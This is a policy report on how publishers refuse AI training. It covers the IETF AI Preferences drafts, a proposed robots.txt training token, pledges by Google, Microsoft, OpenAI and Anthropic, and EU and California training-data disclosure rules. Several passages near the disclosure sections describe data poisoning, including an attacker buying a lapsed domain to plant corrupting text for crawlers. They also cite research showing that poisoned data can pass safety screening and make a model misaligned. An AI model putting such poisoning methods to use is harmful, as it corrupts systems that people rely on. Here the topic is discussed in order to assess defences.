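Protocols newer than robots.txt will find it hard to pass a test of wide use. TDMRep, a format created to express reservations under the directive, lets a publisher state its terms for mining in a file on its site. The IPTC checked roughly 500 publishers and found the file at nine, far fewer than refuse CCBot in robots.txt. Publishers have little reason to adopt a signal that developers ignore, and developers can ignore it because so few sites use it. An official list could solve this problem, but only if the Commission is willing to include protocols before they are widely used. According to Cooper, the drafting of the code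 helped prompt the IETF's work on AI preferences.

### Replacing the opt-out

Many authors and publishers want the law to require consent before training, or at least payment. Their best argument is that silence is weak evidence of what people want. Most of the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of robots.txt, yet under Article 4 a developer may treat their silence as permission. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution that called for fair payment and much more disclosure about training data.

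Supporters of the present rule reply that nobody could obtain a licence for every page of the web. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that the opt-out keeps data accessible while leaving rightholders some control, provided that the law makes clear which reservations are valid. Biga also acknowledges that every rule takes something from one side, and suggests that copyright can protect creators against what a model generates even if training is free. That protection worked for GEMA's songwriters because the models repeated their lyrics, but it would not help an essayist whose work helped train a model that never quotes it.

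Germany's coalition government has promised payment for uses of works that are necessary for developing generative AI. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objects in its *policy paper update on AI and copyright* (2026) that no individual work in a Common Crawl snapshot was necessary, although the collection as a whole was. This is a good argument against calculating a separate fee for each work, but a weak one against payment in general, because a levy on developers could be based on the whole collection and collecting societies could divide the money. European countries already fund payments for private copying through levies on devices and blank media.

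According to Schrepel, Szpunar, too, thought a tariff might be preferable to individual licences where negotiating them is expensive. A levy would still leave authors who object to training unable to refuse, unless the law also kept the opt-out.

Some defenders of the exception worry more about who could afford licences. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, warns in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could lead to a licensing economy dominated by non-European multinationals. It doubts that such an economy would solve the problem of creators' consent or share the revenue fairly. Euroconsumers' *Response to the Call for Evidence for a Copyright Impact Assessment* (2026) also urges the Commission, which is reviewing the rules, not to narrow the mining exceptions for generative AI.

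### Britain's stricter rule

Britain left the EU without implementing the directive. Its own mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies the essay in London to train a commercial model generally needs a licence, whether or not the magazine has opted out.

In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception with an opt-out, similar to Article 4. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against it. In the government's online survey, 3% of respondents supported the proposal, while 88% wanted the law to require licences in every case. Respondents chose to take part and many worked in creative industries, so the figures don't measure public opinion. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

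Britain's stricter rule is also easier to avoid, by training abroad. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over the training of Stable Diffusion but dropped that part of the case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's claim that the model was an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. A British publisher therefore has no British claim over training in Virginia, even though its rights against a developer in London can be stronger than a French publisher's against one in Paris. The EU requires a developer to have a policy on reservations before it sells a model in Europe, even if it trained the model in Virginia.

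## 2025 and 2026: the attempt to agree on one signal against AI training

The EU requires model developers to respect refusals that software can read, but publishers must choose among about a dozen ways of writing one. In early 2025 the IETF, which had standardised robots.txt three years before, started a working group called AI Preferences to agree on a common signal, but the group has not finished. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and an engineer at Anthropic announced support for a simpler signal that the group had not yet considered.

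The group's charter covers building blocks for expressing preferences about the development and use of AI models, but excludes technical means of enforcing those preferences. Mark Nottingham went over these limits at a meeting in March 2026, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), which is AI-generated and carries a warning that it may be inaccurate. Like robots.txt, the finished standard would be voluntary.

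Members divided the work between two drafts. One defines a vocabulary for the uses a site can allow or refuse, and the other describes how to attach those preferences to a page. Most of the arguments have been about the vocabulary.

### Defining AI training

An early version on the IETF's website had five categories: text and data mining, AI training, generative AI training, search, and AI inference (running a finished model). The editors are Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla.

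In September 2025 the group held a last call, when members say whether a draft is ready to go forward for approval. The draft under review, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary*, described AI training as "the application of machine learning to data to produce or improve a model". Read literally, that covers training a spam filter or search-ranking software as well as a chatbot. The last call ended on 18 September without consensus.

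The current version is narrower. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines AI training as "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". An asset is any digital file or stream of data, so the example magazine's essay is one. Google would be doing AI training if it trained Gemini on the essay or fine-tuned an existing model on it. Using the essay to train a model that only ranks search results, with or without giving reasons for the rankings, would not count as AI training.

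The definition took several attempts. In August 2026 Keller and Thomson referred to a model "that is used to generate synthetic content". A month later they added models that a developer makes available for that purpose, which covers companies that publish a model for others to run but never run it themselves. They also excluded training for models that do only non-generative work, even if those models could write text.

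That exclusion depends on how a developer later uses the model. A company might train a model on the essay to sort customer complaints, then release the same model as a chatbot the following year. The model would then count as generative, but the company would already have trained on the essay.

The definition also does not cover copying. Archiving the essay doesn't change any model's parameters, so Common Crawl could collect and republish it without violating a refusal of AI training. The refusal would apply only when a developer trained on the copy, and by then the developer might not know about the refusal.

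Keller and Thomson have drafted a passage that would require anyone distributing a trained model to pass on the preferences attached to its training data, or else state which uses of the model fit those preferences. This would give outsiders a little of the provenance information they now lack. The group has not decided whether to keep the passage, and the vocabulary begins with a warning that none of its contents reflect consensus.

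### The quarrel over search

Many site operators want to appear in search results without contributing to AI training. That preference is hard to specify, because search engines train and run AI models to decide which pages to show. If refusing training also kept a page out of those models, a search engine could not promise to rank it properly. Some members had the opposite concern, that search engines would refuse to list sites unless they accepted AI training.

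Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) recounts that the group met in Zürich in October 2025 and began to consider categories based on what a system produces instead of what goes into it. Microsoft had suggested a similar approach, under which a site could specify whether a page's content might appear in a search engine's output, and whether it might appear only as exact excerpts with a link. The site would not try to control how the search engine processed the page internally.

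The Zürich proposal failed under closer scrutiny. By March 2026 the editors had removed the disputed terms on AI output and the exceptions for search, and the chairs were asking for a "minimum viable product". Microsoft's approach continued as a separate draft, which the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page still listed in July as a candidate for adoption.

By August the vocabulary again included search, now defined as an application whose main purpose is to select pages and send people to them. Each result must link to the original, and any excerpt must help the user judge whether the page is relevant. Summaries don't count. A site that allows search also allows the engine to train models on its pages if those models are used only for search as defined here, even if the site otherwise refuses AI training.

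The magazine could therefore allow search and refuse training. Google could still use the essay to improve its rankings, but the search permission would not cover summarising the essay in an AI Overview.

Such a summary would fall under AI use, the category that Keller and Thomson added in September. AI use covers giving an asset to a generative model as input when the user has not provided the asset directly, so it includes most grounding. The group has not decided whether a user who supplies only a web address has provided the page.

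The answer determines how the category would apply to a fetcher such as ChatGPT-User. If a reader asks ChatGPT a general question about rain and it finds the essay, the essay is an input that the reader did not provide. But if the reader pastes in the essay's address and asks for a summary, OpenAI could argue that the reader provided the essay and that the magazine's refusal of AI use would therefore not apply. OpenAI already makes a similar argument about robots.txt. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, reported in November that discussion of this category was still contentious, while members had mostly agreed on search for the time being.

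### Attaching a preference to a page

The second draft adds a line called Content-Usage. A server can send it along with a page, or a site operator can write it in robots.txt, as Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, explain. Adapted to the magazine, their example would read:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
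```

A crawler reading this group may fetch every page. AI training is refused for the essay and permitted for the press releases, because the rule with the longest matching path applies, as it does for Allow and Disallow. If two Content-Usage lines for the same path conflict, the refusal applies, whereas a tie between Allow and Disallow is resolved in favour of crawling.

A usage preference applies only to pages that the crawler may fetch, so a page that the magazine disallows has none. This makes sense for a crawler that obeys, but someone who obtains the page another way has no stated preference to follow.

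The draft also acknowledges that refusals often come late. It applies the preference in force when a crawler fetched the page, and a change takes effect only after the crawler has read the new robots.txt and fetched the page again. If CCBot collected the essay in August and the magazine added `train-ai=n` in September, the August copy would carry no refusal. This rule lets a crawler's operator know which preference applies when it collects a page. But a developer could train on the August copy years later, knowing that the magazine now objects, and still comply with the draft.

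Illyes and Thomson acknowledge that a preference embedded in a file would travel with every copy. But each file type would need its own method, and plain text, the format of training sets such as C4, has no standard place for a preference.

Another drawback of Content-Usage is that it does nothing until each crawler's operator updates its software. Google's robots.txt software, for example, discards lines it doesn't recognise, as Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Even a crawler that already reads Cloudflare's Content Signals would need an update, because Cloudflare's label is `ai-train` and the IETF draft's is `train-ai`.

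The group had planned to send both drafts to the IETF's steering group for approval in August 2026, but it published new versions instead. The attachment draft had lapsed in the spring, and Illyes and Thomson revived it in August.

| Draft | Latest version | Expires | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Eighth revision, September 2026 | 18 March 2027 | Adopted by the working group, no consensus on the text |
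| Attachment | Fifth revision, 19 August 2026 | 20 February 2027 | Adopted by the working group |
| Policy token | First version, 30 October 2026 | 3 May 2027 | One person's submission |

### A purpose in place of a crawler's name

The policy token came from Kevin Kelley, Anthropic's technical lead for standards. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, takes the vocabulary's definition of AI training and needs no new kind of line in robots.txt. The draft's example, which Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces, is:

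```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a purpose, `__usage_ai-training`, where it would normally name a crawler. No crawler has that name, and the rules below that line express a preference about training instead of a request about fetching.

Suppose the magazine publishes these lines. The longest matching path applies, as usual, so the magazine has stated a preference against training on /essays/rain.html and in favour of training on a page such as /press-kit/logo.html.

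This design suits existing robots.txt parsers, which take a crawler's name and a path and return a yes or a no. To support the token, OpenAI could run the same check twice, first with "GPTBot" to decide whether to fetch the essay and then with `__usage_ai-training` to decide whether to train on it. The token also follows the standard's rule that a crawler's name may contain only letters, hyphens and underscores. A crawler that isn't programmed to recognize the token will skip the group because the name doesn't match its own.

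Kelley also wanted operators to be able to state a preference without repeating rules they had already written. Since several names can share a group, the magazine could add a single line to the group it wrote for OpenAI and Anthropic:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
Disallow: /press/embargoed/
```

The new line extends the refusal to any participating company, including one whose crawler the magazine admits for search. But `Allow: /press/`, which still lets GPTBot fetch the press releases, now also signals to every developer that the magazine accepts training on those pages. An operator who copies the line may grant more than they intended.

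The token's one departure from ordinary robots.txt is that the wildcard group never matches it. A crawler with no group of its own normally obeys the wildcard group, so a developer has to adjust its parser slightly. The exception is sensible because many operators wrote their wildcard rules years ago with search engines in mind, and most of those rules exclude a few directories and leave everything else open. If they applied to the token, millions of sites would appear to favour AI training.

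Because of this exception, old refusals don't count either. Under Kelley's draft, a robots.txt file without the token expresses no preference about training, and every such file on the web lacked the token when he submitted the draft. Reuters, for instance, has Google on its allowlist and would have to add the token to tell Google through this signal not to train on its articles.

The token also has no effect on crawling. Sasson notes that a training crawler that respects it may still request the page. The developer is then supposed to leave the page out of training. If the magazine replaced its GPTBot rule with the token, it could no longer tell from its server log whether OpenAI was complying.

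### What four companies promised

In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI commits to honouring the token for "foundational generative AI training" and aims to start "in the coming months". It will also continue to respect rules for its own crawlers, but it has not explained what happens if the two conflict, for example if a site allows GPTBot but refuses training through the token. OpenAI calls the effort voluntary, and it published the post *Fair use benefits everyone* on the same day, so it was presumably not conceding that it needs permission.

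Reports differ on whether Anthropic already honours the token. Abu-Fadel wrote that the company was rolling out support, while Sasson wrote that it had announced nothing by 30 October. Kelley told the working group the same day that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft" and that support across its services would take time, but he did not say when it would be live. A publisher that wants to refuse Anthropic should therefore keep its rule for ClaudeBot.

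| Company | Start | Effect on grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work has begun, no live date | None announced |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | None announced |
| Google | Early 2027 | Refuses grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI too |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | None, because grounding has its own setting |

From 2027, Google will treat the token as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site has rules for Google-Extended itself, according to an announcement by John Mueller quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). Google added a note to its crawler documentation that narrows the date to early 2027.

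Google-Extended controls both whether Google trains future Gemini models on a page and whether the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's AI service for businesses, can use the page as a source for answers (grounding). A magazine that uses the token to refuse training therefore also disappears from Gemini's sourced answers. Google's documentation describes no way to refuse training but allow grounding. The token does not affect AI Overviews or AI Mode, which have a separate opt-out in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners.

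Microsoft separated the two uses, so a site can refuse training through the token and still let Copilot cite its articles. Each page also has a grounding setting with three values: allow (the default), refuse, and `DisallowExtended`. The last lets Microsoft's own products draw on the page but keeps it out of Web IQ, the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Operators can also put a training preference in the code of a single page, where it overrides robots.txt. None of these choices affects a page's place in ordinary Bing results.

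Microsoft is replacing an older opt-out that used the tags NoArchive and NoCache. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) summarises the timeline in Microsoft's post, in which the new preferences take effect on 1 February 2027 and the old tags remain valid until 1 March. Sasson gives the same dates, but Abu-Fadel gives 1 February as the date when Microsoft will retire the old tags for AI.

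Sites that use the old tags could easily lose their protection during the changeover. Once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on every page, so an operator who converts ten pages as a trial withdraws the refusal from all the others. From 15 December 2026, sites that still use the old tags can record a grounding preference in Microsoft's Webmaster Tools that lasts until 30 September 2027.

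Meta has not committed to the token. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said in a post on X that Meta strongly favoured letting publishers say how others may use their work. According to Technical SEO News, which published Sasson's article, Meta's new commercial terms took effect on the day of the other companies' announcements and let it crawl the website of any business that uses its products and train AI on the content. Such terms could override the token even if Meta supported it. Keller and Thomson note that a contract permitting a use will probably prevail over a machine-readable refusal, unless the contract provides otherwise.

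### Window dressing or a working standard

The token has no official status. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and more than 1,000 individual drafts arrive each year, according to Cooper. The working group may adopt Kelley's draft, merge it into the attachment draft or do neither. Alex Springer, technical lead at the publishers' standards coalition SPUR, said that companies collectively backing a draft before the IETF had finished reviewing it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. Cooper also said that people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had been active in the group, but OpenAI had contributed very little.

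Springer has a point about the sequence, because once four large companies have built support for one design, members who prefer another have little bargaining power left. The companies can reply that the group had not produced a standard in nearly two years, and that publishers wanted something they could use.

Springer also objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. The draft does not formally do this, because a file without the token expresses no preference, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should assume in that case. But Springer is right in practice, because a developer that considers its training lawful will go ahead unless it finds a refusal. Adding a new line to robots.txt also does not help the artists who had never heard of the file.

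Others criticise what the token leaves out. Cooper finds the lack of a matching token for search notable, given that Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market. The two companies could have given sites a simple way to allow search while refusing AI training, using a definition that the working group had mostly agreed on. The token also doesn't cover the retrieval of content when a chatbot answers a question, which has become an important part of some licensing deals. It therefore doesn't help publishers worried about losing readers to chatbot answers, except at Google, where a single refusal covers both training and grounding.

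Paul Bannister of Raptive called the token "window dressing" because the companies' promises don't cover pages they buy or take from Common Crawl. A developer could close part of this gap by checking for the token in Common Crawl's stored robots.txt files before training, but none of the four companies has said it will. Bannister still thought the token was worth adding as one more measure among many.

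The case for the token depends largely on the companies that support it. If operators add the line because Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic read it, other developers will find it on many sites, and it may become the usual way to refuse training whatever the IETF decides. Cooper considers this possible. The line would also replace a list of crawler names that small publishers cannot keep up to date, and it would cover any new crawler from a participating company as soon as it launched.

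The token could also help European publishers, because it addresses everyone who trains models and so avoids the gap the Amsterdam court found in refusals that name particular crawlers. A court would still have to accept the token as a valid reservation of rights. Google maintains that the token is consistent with the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to follow robots.txt. But the Code refers to RFC 9309, under which `__usage_ai-training` is the name of a crawler that doesn't exist.

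Participants in the IETF's work on a common signal disagreed over whether to include a category that would let sites refuse every automated use at once. Critics called it too broad because it would rule out uses that nobody has thought of yet, as was once true of AI training. Supporters answered that site owners are entitled to that preference, and that an early refusal might have given authors a basis for negotiating payment. The current vocabulary has no such category.

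Members also discussed good reasons to override a preference, including research, archiving, accessibility and the detection of illegal content. Keller and Thomson did not list these as exceptions. They write that a preference leaves copyright exceptions intact and that whoever receives it can choose whether to follow it. The university in Leiden could therefore train its model on the essay under the EU's research exception, even if the magazine used the token.

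A university might not use that freedom if it is unsure of the law, or if its software drops every page that carries a refusal. The risk grows if hosting companies add the token to their customers' files by default, as Carbonmade did with its refusals of GPTBot and CCBot. Researchers who follow the norm would then lose pages whose authors had never objected to their work.

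## What developers must disclose about training data

However the magazine words its refusal, it can't inspect a training set to check whether a developer left the essay out. The EU and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, which might help. A regulator or safety researcher examining a frontier model (one of the most capable available) would also have questions about its training data beyond copyright.

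| Question about the training data | Bearing of a crawling refusal |
|---|---|
| Did the developer have the right to use it? | Direct, because it records a site's objection |
| Does it contain personal data? | Slight, because it may keep out some pages about people |
| Does it contain hazardous material, such as instructions for making weapons? | None |
| Has anyone planted text in it to make the model misbehave? | None |
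| Does it contain the questions used to test the model? | None |

Site operators rarely think about privacy, dangerous content, data poisoning or leaked test questions when they write robots.txt. Someone named in a forum post depends on the forum's operator to block crawlers on her behalf. A virology journal might block GPTBot to protect its subscriptions, while a site that publishes bomb-making instructions admits every crawler. Someone who plants text for a model to learn from wants crawlers to visit. Screening may not catch such text, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Test questions spread as people copy them from site to site, and a model that has already seen the answers will look more capable than it is.

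### The EU's template

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what they trained on. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and is required for open-source models too. It doesn't cover pages that a finished model retrieves to ground its answers, unless the model learns from them.

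A developer that crawls the web must name its crawlers and state their purpose and the first and last month of collection. It must also describe how the crawlers behave, for instance whether they obey robots.txt and respect paywalls, and what kinds of sites they visited, such as news sites, blogs or forums.

The list of domains is the most useful field for a site owner. A developer must name the top 10% of the domains it crawled and used for training, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. C4 drew on about 16 million domains, so with a crawl that broad, a large developer would name 1.6 million and a small or medium-sized one would name 1,000. Developers can provide the list as a downloadable file.

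The longer list would probably include a magazine with decades of long essays but not a poet's 20-page site. Developers name domains only at the level of "example.com", so a blog on a hosting company's domain would appear only as part of the host. If a rightsholder asks whether a developer trained on pages from an unlisted domain, the Commission recommends that the developer answer, but this is voluntary.

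The list also omits pages that reached the developer through someone else's crawler. Datasets that anyone can download, such as Common Crawl's, go in a separate section. For each type of content, such as text or images, a developer must name every dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets it used. It must describe private datasets from data brokers but needn't name them unless they are publicly known. For licensed data, it only has to disclose that it has licences and which types of content they cover. If OpenAI bought the essay from a scraper, the summary might not name the scraper or the magazine.

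### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market. Its answers about crawling are short.

| Field | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Crawler name | GPTBot |
| Behaviour | Designed to respect robots.txt rules for GPTBot and not designed to get around paywalls or CAPTCHAs |
| Collection period | "Approximately March 2013 – May 2026" |
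| Types of content | Reference, educational, scientific, technical, government and general-interest material |
| Top domains | Categories such as technical repositories, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals", with no names |

The form calls for domain names, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells rightsholders to expect a list of the top 10%. OpenAI might cite the Commission's notice, which describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form", but this looks like a weak defence of its answer on domains. OpenAI's categories also don't mention news, so the magazine can only guess whether it counts as a "general-interest" site.

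The collection period includes March 2013, but OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and introduced GPTBot in August 2023, so GPTBot can't have collected anything then. The date may refer to old pages that OpenAI later obtained from an archive, but OpenAI doesn't explain it. If an earlier crawler gathered some of the data, site owners still don't know its name.

OpenAI's answer about public datasets is more helpful. The company names Common Crawl and says it takes steps to apply robots.txt rules for GPTBot to such datasets, where those rules are available for the domains in them. OpenAI may therefore have dropped the essay from its copy of Common Crawl, even though the magazine disallowed only GPTBot and forgot CCBot. The magazine can't confirm this, because OpenAI doesn't give the date of the robots.txt files it checks or the number of pages it removed.

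OpenAI also doesn't identify which of Common Crawl's crawls it used. The latest collection date it gives is 6 August 2026, and Common Crawl's August crawl began the next day. A page first captured in that crawl should therefore have come too late for GPT-6 Astra's training data. This isn't certain, because OpenAI says only that "some data" was collected no later than 6 August.

The essay could also have entered the training data indirectly. OpenAI reports training on people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, and on synthetic data generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A reader may have pasted the essay into a conversation, or one of the older models may have been trained on it. OpenAI's descriptions of the older models' training data help little, since it described GPT-5.5's private datasets in the same words.

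### Grading the summaries

The largest developers were slow to comply. In 2025 OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of their training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In March 2026 the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published summaries in the required form.

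The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish research group, had found 39 training data summaries, only one from a Chinese developer (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, including some from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The threat of fines seems to have led to more disclosure than the duty alone did, although AIAL lists another 46 models that it believes need a summary but couldn't find one for.

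AIAL grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
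| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades depend on AIAL's own scoring method, but some of AIAL's findings are easy to check. In August, it found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Mistral had not given the name of its crawler, so a site owner reading its summary would not know which crawler to list in robots.txt. Most developers that used Common Crawl did not say which version they used. The high grades for Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative suggest the form is workable, though neither has a frontier model to protect from competitors.

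The form barely covers the safety questions. Developers must describe how they remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, but that doesn't include a published virology paper, which is legal even if it would help someone make a weapon. The form also has no field for planted text or for overlap between training data and tests.

### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems available to Californians, including free ones, that developers have released or substantially updated since January 2022. Developers must post on their websites a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train each system.

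*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the 12 topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, and when the developer collected the data. A developer must also disclose whether it bought or licensed the data and whether any of it is personal or protected by copyright. No topic requires the developer to list crawled domains, name a crawler or explain how it treats opt-outs. The law sets no penalty of its own, but an analysis for the state Assembly identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it.

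The filings are as general as the law allows, and perhaps too general to comply with it. OpenAI's filing groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. It says collection began around 2018, five years later than the date in the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra. The two dates may measure different things, but they give a site owner two answers about which of its old pages OpenAI could have collected. xAI's filing also names broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator could learn from it only that Grok might have been trained on her website.

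*Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises both Anthropic's filing and the law. Developers have to state when they first used a dataset, but not whether it contains information about biological weapons or material from the tests used to evaluate their models. They also do not have to explain the specific steps they took to filter out such material.

xAI sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague about how much detail developers owe. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that information about training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown that its own was, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California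 AI training data transparency law* (2026). He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.

xAI hasn't lost the case. Bernal wrote that it had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", a line quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely than other speech. xAI appealed, and at the Ninth Circuit's hearing on 18 November Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply.

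Senator Peter Welch has proposed a narrower tool in Congress. His TRAIN Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena for records identifying their work if they believe in good faith that a developer trained on it. This would help the magazine more than a summary would, since the magazine wants to know about one essay, but it would not help a researcher worried about poisoned data.

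### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored developers on their disclosures, giving each company one point for each of 100 pieces of information, or indicators, that it discloses adequately. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025), found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40, and that training data was among the areas where companies were most opaque.

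Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since the 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI dropped from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top two places, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Companies generally scored poorly on both groups of data indicators, which cover how they acquired the data and what it contains.

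One indicator, which directly concerns robots.txt, requires a company that crawls the web to disclose its crawler's name and the opt-out protocol it follows. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic earned this point. This is among the easiest data questions for a company to answer, because site owners need the crawler's name before they can refuse it. A company can earn the point even if its crawler ignores the protocol. The scores predate the EU summaries that the largest developers published in 2026. Those summaries would probably earn a few more points for crawler names and very few for the contents of the data.

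### Trade secrets

xAI sets out the case for secrecy in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A model is only as good as its data, so developers spend heavily on finding good sources, especially ones that their competitors have missed. A competitor that could read a list of those sources would get the benefit without the search. Consumers, xAI argues, care how well a model performs and have little use for technical details about datasets. In its reply brief to the Ninth Circuit, it added that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

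Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much. A company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing a clever filtering method. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries under the same law, and information that general would not usually be a trade secret. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California, compares the summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a second brief supporting California, which argues that large companies control access to information about how their systems work and that transparency laws can break that control.

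An ingredient label is a fair comparison for AB 2013 but a poor one for the EU's list of domains, which is far more detailed. A rival could search 1.6 million domain names for specialist sites it had overlooked, though its crawler may already have found them on the public web. The Commission doesn't require developers to reveal how much they took from each site or how they mixed their sources, and those choices are harder for a competitor to work out. Open Future (2024) argued before the form existed that trade secrets should not be a blanket excuse for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to want. The Commission's compromise, which requires more detail about public sources than private ones, seems about right in principle, but developers aren't filling in the part about domains.

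Developers may want to leave the field vague because they fear lawsuits, not only competition. Reddit is suing Anthropic over scraping, and a list with reddit.com near the top would be useful to Reddit's lawyers. But according to the AI Act's preamble, one purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so fear of lawsuits is a poor argument for vagueness.

### Security and disclosure to auditors

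Fuller disclosure could also help an attacker. If a developer's list of sources included a small site whose domain registration had lapsed, someone could buy the domain, fill it with text designed to corrupt a model, and wait for the crawler to return. A detailed account of which pages contained hazardous material would help someone trying to make a weapon find that material faster.

This is a good reason to withhold some details, particularly about hazardous material. It is a weaker reason to withhold the names of all domains, because an attacker can already assume that developers train on popular sites and Common Crawl. Secrecy also excludes outsiders who might find planted text. Hattingh argues that the public should know where training data comes from, partly because the data may be poisoned or may contain leaked test questions that make evaluations unreliable.

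A developer could instead show the details only to a regulator or an independent auditor. Hattingh acknowledges that this might meet some of the public's interest with less harm to the company. It suits the safety questions well, which a list of domains could not answer. An auditor with access to the data could search it for test questions or weapon recipes without publishing the findings.

Disclosing training data only to an auditor suits copyright less well, because the millions of site owners and authors with a claim still wouldn't know whether their work was used. The auditor could help them by running an enquiry service. A magazine, for example, could submit its domain and learn whether the training set contained pages from it, without seeing the rest of the list. The Commission recommends something similar, but with developers rather than an auditor answering the requests, and the AI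 Office won't check for individual works itself.

An auditor would need access to the data, not just the developer's account of it. In a copyright case against Meta in California, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

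## Checking whether a refusal was honoured

Suppose an auditor does get access to a developer's data, and the example magazine asks her to check the developer's claim: "We did not train this model on example.com after it refused on 1 September 2026." The developer could mean that its crawler fetched nothing from the site after that date, or that it left the site's pages out of all later training, no matter when it had collected them. If the crawler copied the essay in August and the developer trained on the copy in November, the claim is true in the first sense and false in the second.

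### The records behind one claim

To prove the stricter version, the auditor would need seven kinds of record.

| Record | Purpose | How a developer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated copy of robots.txt | Fixes the date of the refusal | Difficult if an outside archive has a copy |
| Crawl logs | List what the developer's crawlers fetched, and when | Delete lines, or crawl under another name |
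| Dataset manifest with hashes | Lists every document in the training set | Leave documents out |
| Search for copies elsewhere | Finds the essay at other addresses | Search only for exact matches |
| Purchase records | List text bought from brokers and scrapers | Leave out a contract |
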